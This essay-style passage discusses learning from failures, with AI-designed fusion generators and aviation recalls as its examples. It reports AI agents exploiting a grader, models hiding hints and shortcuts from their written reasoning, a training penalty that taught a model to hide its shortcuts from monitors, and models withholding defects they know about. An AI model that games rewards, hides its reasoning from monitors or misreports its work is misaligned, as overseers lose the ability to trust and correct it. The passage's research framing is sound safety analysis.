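Models sometimes raise objections without being rewarded for it. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes, but about a quarter of the agents reported the cheating.

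### Defects that a model knows about but does not report

A model might predict a defect without reporting it, even when asked. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge* to the problem of getting such information out of a model.

Suppose a model's internal calculations predict that a generator wall will crack in its fifteenth year. The developer trains the model to answer questions about its designs, and engineers mark the answers. The model could learn to report its own prediction, or to report what an engineer would conclude from the evidence. Either habit would earn full marks unless the engineers are mistaken. In those cases the two answers differ, and the engineers would mark the honest one wrong.

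If the developer trains only on questions that the engineers can answer correctly, both habits get the same marks, so the marks don't determine which one the model learns. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the honest habit, and for each one found a possible case where it would fail.

A model's written reasoning provides only some of the missing information. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reading a model's internal activity might reveal more, but Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods and found that none could reliably detect when a model believed it was being tested.

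Eliciting latent knowledge matters when a model has found a defect but leaves it out of its answer. The coding agents in Foresight-SWE had a simpler problem, since they had not looked for the defects.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

A developer who finds shortcuts in a model's written reasoning may be tempted to penalise them there. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. No released model came from that run.

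*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while those the model discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on open discussion would therefore have shown a slight improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

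In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. But models can hide information even without a penalty. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the clues in the tone of its summaries.

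OpenAI researchers reported a similar danger in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025. Under light training, including a monitor of the reasoning in the reward made agents more capable and better behaved. Under heavy training, the agents kept exploiting the tests at a significant rate but hid their intent. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that the damage depends on whether a reward conflicts with writing the reasoning out clearly. For example, a length penalty led a model to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret, while rewards without such a conflict left the reasoning readable.

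Google uses its monitors to find and repair weaknesses in its training environments. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it avoids training models against the monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. A developer can follow the same rule with a generator's safety report. If the model loses points for each leak mentioned in the report, it can raise its score by fixing the leak or by leaving it out of the report. Penalising the tritium that instruments detect in the air gives the model more reason to fix the leak, provided it can't influence the instruments or their placement. The developer can then leave the written warnings out of the reward and use them to decide what to measure next.

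## Releasing in stages and learning from failures in use

Outcomes include failures in customers' garages. If a generator's wall cracks in its ninth year, the manufacturer learns something that no test measured and can correct the next design. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) recommends looking for hazards during design, but accepts that operators will inevitably discover some later, through near misses or accidents. Outcome feedback might therefore leave a hazard undetected only until enough people have used the product for long enough.

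### How manufacturers find and correct failures after release

In a staged release, a manufacturer sells to a few buyers first and expands if nothing goes wrong. This works well for rare failures. Suppose the generator explodes once in 10,000 starts, a flaw that would probably not show up in 3,000 starts in training. A thousand buyers who each start their machine once a day make 30,000 starts in a month, which gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one explosion and an average of three. If the manufacturer had sold to a million people at once, there would have been about 3,000 explosions in the same month.

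Instruments inside the machines can show the conditions in which buyers run the machines, including the impure fuel and cold sheds that the test left out. But the instruments record only what someone chose to measure, so they can miss the same hazards the test missed.

People can report problems that no instrument measures. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system so that airlines could learn from each other's near misses. Reports alone don't show how common a problem is. Working that out also requires knowing how many machines are in use and how old they are.

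Inspectors can find damage before it causes a failure by taking apart machines that still work, as TK Global did with airbag inflators from old cars. They need to know which part to examine, and the damage has to be visible long enough before the part breaks for an inspection to catch it. The manufacturer can then recall the affected machines to repair or replace them, provided it knows which ones contain the flawed part and their owners respond.

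### Airliner accidents since the 1960s

Commercial aviation has used all of these methods for decades, and its record is the best evidence for learning from failures. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7 per cent a year. Engineers achieved this even though they could not have tested an airliner long enough to show such a low risk in advance.

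Learning from accidents explains only part of the improvement, since engines, navigation and pilot training also got better for other reasons. Many people also died in the accidents that provided the lessons. In 1972 alone, airliner accidents killed more than 2,000 people.

Aviation is unusually well suited to learning from failures in use. A crash is hard to overlook, investigators can usually recover the wreckage, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same model. Passengers and crew face the greatest risk, so airlines lose business if flying seems too dangerous. People living next to a leaking generator have much less influence because they aren't the ones who bought it.

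Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses aviation as an example of a strong shared interest in safety, but warns that AI is changing faster than markets and institutions can adapt. Similarly, Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety standards can take years to change and so fall behind the technology they cover.

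### A million generators before the first crack

Slow damage is a harder case. Suppose a manufacturer sells 200,000 generators every January. No walls fail in the first five years, but 0.1 per cent of each year's batch fail in their sixth year, 1 per cent in their seventh and 4 per cent in their eighth.

| Year of sales | Generators sold so far | Wall failures that year, without a recall |
|---|---|---|
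| 5 | 1.0 million | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 million | 200 |
| 7 | 1.4 million | 2,200 |
| 8 | 1.6 million | 10,200 |

By the time the first wall fails, more than a million generators with the same weakness are in use. The first 200 failures may not cause much alarm, since they affect only one machine in 6,000. Engineers would recognise that wear-out had begun only if they sorted the failures by age and saw that all came from the oldest batch.

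If they do recognise it, a recall can still prevent most of the damage. Suppose the manufacturer stops selling the design at the end of year six and repairs 300,000 machines a year, starting with the oldest. The recall takes four years, but every machine is repaired by the end of its seventh year. If the manufacturer spends two more years investigating while sales continue, 1.6 million machines will need repair, and the oldest will be entering their ninth year when repairs begin. This assumes that a repair exists and that workers can safely do it on a wall that neutrons have made radioactive.

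The manufacturer could get an earlier warning by running some generators harder than its customers do. If 3,000 machines run for three times the normal hours, they accumulate six years of wear in two years. By then there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one has failed, and customers own 400,000 generators rather than 1.2 million. This works for damage that depends on running time, but it would not have helped with Takata's inflators, which absorbed moisture while the cars were parked.

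### Contaminated metal in Pratt & Whitney's engines

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, an engine that powers many Airbus A320neo airliners, shows how well learning from failures in use can work and how long it can take. Fast-spinning disks made from metal powder carry the engine's blades. According to AirInsight, powder from one of the company's own plants contained microscopic iron particles. Such contamination can contribute to cracks. Aviation Week's *FAA Mandates Pratt & Whitney PW1100G Checks, Reveals Potential New Issue* dates the affected parts from late 2015 to early 2021, while AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections* gives an end date in the third quarter of 2021.

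The first warning came in March 2020, when a contaminated turbine disk broke in a V2500, an older engine than the geared turbofan, on a Vietnam Airlines Airbus. In July 2022, Pratt identified about 2,070 suspect disks in geared turbofans and recommended checking them with ultrasound at the engines' next maintenance visit. The FAA required turbine disk inspections that October.

Two months later, an A320neo had to abort its take-off after part of an engine broke apart. The FAA (2023) identified the part as a compressor rotor. The compulsory inspections covered turbine disks, where the known flaw had first appeared, so they could not have caught this failure.

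Pratt's parent company, RTX, told investors about the problem on 25 July 2023, more than seven years after Pratt began making the affected parts and over three years after the first disk broke. RTX (2023) described "a rare condition in powder metal" and expected to remove about 200 engines early, by mid-September.

The inspection plan expanded that autumn. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2023) of 11 September called for inspecting disks every 2,800 to 3,800 flights and retiring them after 5,000 to 7,000. At five flights a day, that means an inspection about every two years and new disks after roughly three or four. In October, FlightGlobal reported that two other geared turbofan models also had potentially defective parts. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024) then extended the inspections to compressor rotors. Investigators had concluded that all powdered-metal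 parts from certain production runs could fail significantly earlier than previously thought.

There is no single figure for the number of engines recalled. RTX expected 600 to 700 more workshop visits by the end of 2026 than Pratt had forecast at the start of 2023. These visits probably overlap with the 1,200 engines announced in July, because Pratt made its forecast before that announcement. AirInsight's *RTX expects GTF groundings to peak this quarter* treats them as additional. AirInsight also reported that RTX expected grounded aircraft to peak at 350 in early 2024. The gross cost was $6 billion to $7 billion.

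Learning from use worked in this case. Neither engine failure killed anyone, and the failure of an older engine led Pratt to a flaw in a newer one. More testing of the original design might not have revealed the flaw, since an engine built from clean powder would have passed. The success depended on parts that workshops could trace, inspect and replace, and on aircraft that can fly on one engine.

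### When every machine has the same design

The contaminated powder spread one flaw across several engine models. If an AI system produces a very good generator design, manufacturers everywhere may copy it, and any flaw in it will then be in every machine they build from it.

Suppose each generator design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, and people own 1.2 million generators. If the machines are split equally among 100 independent designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one design is flawed, but each flawed design affects only 12,000 machines. If all the machines share one design, there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all 1.2 million do. The average number of flawed machines is 12,000 in both cases, but with a single design, one flaw puts every owner at risk.

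Copying also makes a recall harder. Airlines with other types of aircraft could keep flying those while Pratt replaced its disks. A country that got most of its electricity from one generator design might have to choose between running machines it knew to be dangerous and shutting off the power.

Sharing one design across many machines helps engineers find rare faults quickly, because a million copies running at once accumulate a million hours of use every hour. It also lets engineers develop one repair for every copy. These advantages are greatest for faults that appear early and cause limited damage. A larger fleet of new machines gives little extra warning of wear-out, because the machines all have to age first.

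Using several designs helps only if their flaws really are independent, which is unlikely if the same AI model produced them all.

### Wentworth's case against trial and error

In 2022 Wentworth argued that people will probably survive powerful AI if they can handle its dangers by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on the situations where this process fails. He described several, which apply to generators as well as to AI systems.

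Incentives can hide problems. Wentworth imagined an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some programmers fix errors, but others stop the software from reporting them, so customers have the same trouble and the executive no longer hears about it. A generator manufacturer could create a similar problem if it trained its next AI model on warranty claims. The model could earn a higher reward by designing walls that last longer or walls that crack just after the warranty expires.

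People also may not know what to look for. Wentworth's example was leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but gradually poisoned people over decades. A laboratory test of the engine could not have revealed that. The history supports his argument less than he suggests, because workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924 and public health experts warned about it soon afterwards. Acting on the evidence was the slowest step in this case, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars did not stop until 2021.

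Wentworth also imagined a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, another calls it harmless, and the lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them. He could try some, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he may not be able to trust. Still, a pinch of gunpowder does much less damage than a barrel, so a small trial could settle the question with little harm. Staged release also depends on small trials doing less damage, and it fails when even the smallest trial can do enormous harm.

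The last difficulty is that some harm can't be undone. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth rejected the idea of making an AI system safe by allowing it only reversible actions, because sharing information is irreversible and an AI system that shares none is of little use. Once the system has shared plans for a generator that people can turn into a bomb, nobody can recall those plans the way a factory can recall generators by serial number.

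### The reply from falling accident rates

The commenter who thought Wentworth's conclusion too strong expected accident rates to keep falling towards zero. People learn how accidents happen, handle dangerous technologies more carefully and build tools that catch mistakes, such as software debuggers. AI systems could help with this as they improve, so people would not need to get everything right at the start.

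Wentworth compared each use of an unsafe system to a roll of a die that must eventually come up badly. The commenter replied that if the rolls become rare quickly enough, the total number of rolls stays limited. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent in the first year. If it never falls, a catastrophe is almost certain in the long run. If it falls by 7 per cent a year, as the risk of flying did, the chance that one ever happens is about 13 per cent. If it halves every year, the chance is about 2 per cent.

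The reply is mathematically correct, but something has to produce the improvement it assumes. Aviation became safer partly by studying thousands of deaths, but a technology can't be improved that way if even one catastrophe is intolerable. Engineers then have to reduce the risk by studying near misses and smaller accidents, and through analysis in advance. The risk also has to fall faster than use grows, because a safer machine can still cause more accidents if many more people own one.

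A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 argument objected to dividing cases into those where trial and error works and those where it fails, since it can help to different degrees. Another pointed out that trial and error may find a solution only after more attempts than people have. The number of attempts available varies greatly between designs. If wear-out takes six years to appear and a correction takes one, a generator manufacturer gets three attempts in 21 years. Django's developers usually fix a reported bug within a week, so they could make hundreds of attempts in the same time.

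The commenter's optimism is justified when a design's failures are obvious and happen one at a time, and the manufacturer can still reach every copy. Airliner engines meet these conditions, and so do factory-built generators if the danger is an occasional explosion. Most software does too, unless it can do damage before anyone reacts. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Old code on that server sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

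Wentworth's argument applies to designs whose harm is gradual and hard to trace to its cause, such as leaded petrol and CFCs, and to designs that nobody can withdraw. A generator can belong to both groups. The manufacturer can reasonably rely on inspections and recalls to deal with some uncertainty about wall life, if it can repair machines faster than they wear out. Before it sells the first machine or publishes the plans, it has to find out whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb.
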